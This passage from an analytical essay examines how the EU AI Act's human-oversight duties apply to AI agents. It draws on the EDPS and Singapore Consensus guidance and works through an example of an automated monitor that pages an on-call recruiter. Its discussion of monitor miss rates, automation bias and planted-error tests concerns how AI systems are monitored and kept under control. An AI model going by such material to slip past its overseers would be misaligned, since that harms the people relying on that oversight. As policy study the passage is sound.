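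The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for Annex I systems from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't expect another extension if the standards are late again.

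The storage agent would probably never be high-risk, because deleting idle disks is not one of the listed uses and a failed billing run doesn't ordinarily endanger anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. The same is probably true of most ordinary coding agents. The storage company would still have to support its staff's AI literacy, as all deployers must, but since July the Act has stated that companies need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

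General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider's intended purpose matters, including the uses its advertising promotes. If a provider presents an agent as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. Read literally, this could make many popular agents high-risk. However, even the final guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

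A deployer can also take on a provider's duties by changing what a system is for. For example, a company might use a coding agent to rank job applicants. Having a person approve the ranking wouldn't necessarily remove those duties. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the test in the draft is the system's actual influence on employment decisions, so a system can be high-risk even when a person formally decides. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also requires agentic systems to be assessed as a whole. A company therefore presumably couldn't avoid the duties by splitting recruitment among several agents, each with a harmless task.

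Agents that operate machinery will come under different rules. The July amendment moved machinery out of the part of the Act to which Article 14 applies directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. The amendment's list of articles that these requirements must reflect includes Article 14 but not Article 26. The manufacturer of an agent-controlled production line will therefore have to make oversight possible, but the factory's duty to assign a competent overseer would have to come from other law.

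Older systems are exempt too, unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Systems intended for public authorities are not exempt, but have until August 2, 2030 to comply. It is unclear whether replacing an agent's underlying model, which a developer may do every few months, counts as a significant change in design. The new model may behave quite differently even if the harness and tools stay the same.

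Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes two more exclusions. Deployers' duties don't apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. Open-source systems are generally exempt, but not if they are high-risk.

### Guidance from Europe and Singapore

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and fitting intentions. The document does not offer a legal interpretation.

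An overseer's ability to intervene depends on the employer as well as on the software. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

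The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) asks organisations to provide decent working conditions, enough time for each review, and protection for people who override the system. It also cites a study of 1,400 human resources and lending professionals by the European Commission's research centre. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair system than from an unfair one, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Training people to spot errors would not fix this, because the problem is partly what their employers want.

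Guidance specific to agents is newer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) sets out research priorities that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries developed around a meeting in May. A companion report gives ten principles for managing agents' risks, four of which concern agents in operation: runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. Separating these principles is sensible because people may be able to stop an agent that they cannot understand.

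The other six principles include giving an agent only the access it needs, making its identity traceable and keeping auditable records. Bengio and colleagues warn that some practices and evidence are much more mature than others, and that arrangements for governing agents are only beginning to emerge. The consensus describes itself as scientific rather than as a policy document, so it creates no legal duties. Its companion report assigns responsibility to cloud platforms and open-source projects as well as developers and deployers, a wider group than Articles 14 and 26 cover.

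DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that, in a statement of November 16, the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers called for more testing and oversight where a deployment is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Adding reversibility to the law would be useful, because Article 14 ties the strength of oversight to risk, autonomy and context but does not mention reversibility separately.

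### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. Overseers who can't catch a system's errors still make it look safe enough to use. When the system fails, the blame can fall on the operator instead of on those who built or bought it.

The EDPS, which cites Green, warns against both effects. It describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. The system's providers had relied on doctors to catch its errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it. The EDPS also recounts how an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian in 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show. Investigators found that this distraction had impaired her response, but also that Uber's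 design had not done enough to ensure that she was paying attention, a flaw that would have remained if they had blamed only the driver.

The AI Act partly protects against this. As *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes, other articles cover risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so a provider can't legally offer oversight as a substitute for a system that works. Articles 14 and 26 also place their duties on companies, not on the person overseeing the system. But a company can still blame that person after an accident, and an authority that checks only for a stop button and a training certificate would miss the problem Green describes.

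One reply is to define the duty by performance in tests. A regulator could require the people and monitors together to stop at least 90% of planted errors within ten minutes, with a limit on false alarms and a new test after each change of model. If they stopped 29 out of 29 independent planted errors, the regulator could be 95% confident that they met the 90% target for errors of that kind. A company whose reviewers caught 13.6% would fail, even if its training records looked good.

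This answers much of the objection, because it makes ineffective oversight visible before an accident. But someone has to choose the planted errors, and companies would prefer obvious ones. A good score also can't show that an organisation should use the system at all, since a benefits agency could pass the test with an algorithm that applies an unfair rule correctly every time.

### Would a monitor with a person on call be enough?

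Suppose an employer uses an agent to reject or shortlist job applicants, which is a high-risk use. An automated monitor checks every rejection before the agent sends it and pages an on-call recruiter about the doubtful ones. The agent rejects 2,000 applicants a day, and the recruiter sees 20 of those cases.

The wording of Article 14 seems to allow this in principle. It requires that people can oversee the system, but not that they approve every decision. The special rule for biometric identification supports this reading, because there the legislators explicitly required people to confirm individual results. The provider may also build oversight measures into the system, and a monitor could be one of them. US rules for brokers go further and require automatic checks wherever software helps to execute a trade.

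Still, Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons", so the monitor can't be the overseer. The recruiter must be able to do all five things on the list, and could fail at any of them.

| Ability in Article 14 | How the recruiter could fall short | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Detect anomalies | They hear only about problems the monitor recognises | Review a random sample of the other 1,980 rejections |
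| Remain aware of automation bias | They take the monitor's silence as proof that all is well | Show them how many planted errors it misses |
| Interpret the output | The alert gives a risk score but no reasons | Show the application beside the job's requirements |
| Override or reverse a decision | The applicant has already taken another job | Delay rejections so that there is time to correct them |
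| Stop the system safely | They are asleep or lack permission | Hold further rejections automatically until somebody answers |

With these remedies, the arrangement would probably satisfy Article 14, and also Article 26 if the recruiter had the training and support to use them. A phone number on a rota probably would not be enough. Bainbridge, whom the EDPS quotes, thought that an operator cannot check in real time whether an automated system follows its rules, and can at best judge its decisions at a higher level. This supports using a monitor for the individual checks, but someone must then check the monitor. Bengio and colleagues note that people may struggle to understand and verify oversight done by AI, and call for research on how to verify it.

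Neither article specifies how quickly the recruiter must respond, how many alerts one person may handle, or how many wrong rejections the monitor may miss. At a miss rate of 17%, the monitor would miss about three of every 20 wrong rejections, and "minimise" could mean either that this is acceptable or that a better monitor is compulsory. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying both articles, which could clarify some of these points.

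Different authorities may also assess different parts of the oversight arrangement. If one company develops both the agent and its general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office will generally supervise the design. A national authority will supervise the employer that decides who is on call. The AI Office could accept a design that relies on someone answering within ten minutes, while the national authority finds that the employer has nobody available at night.
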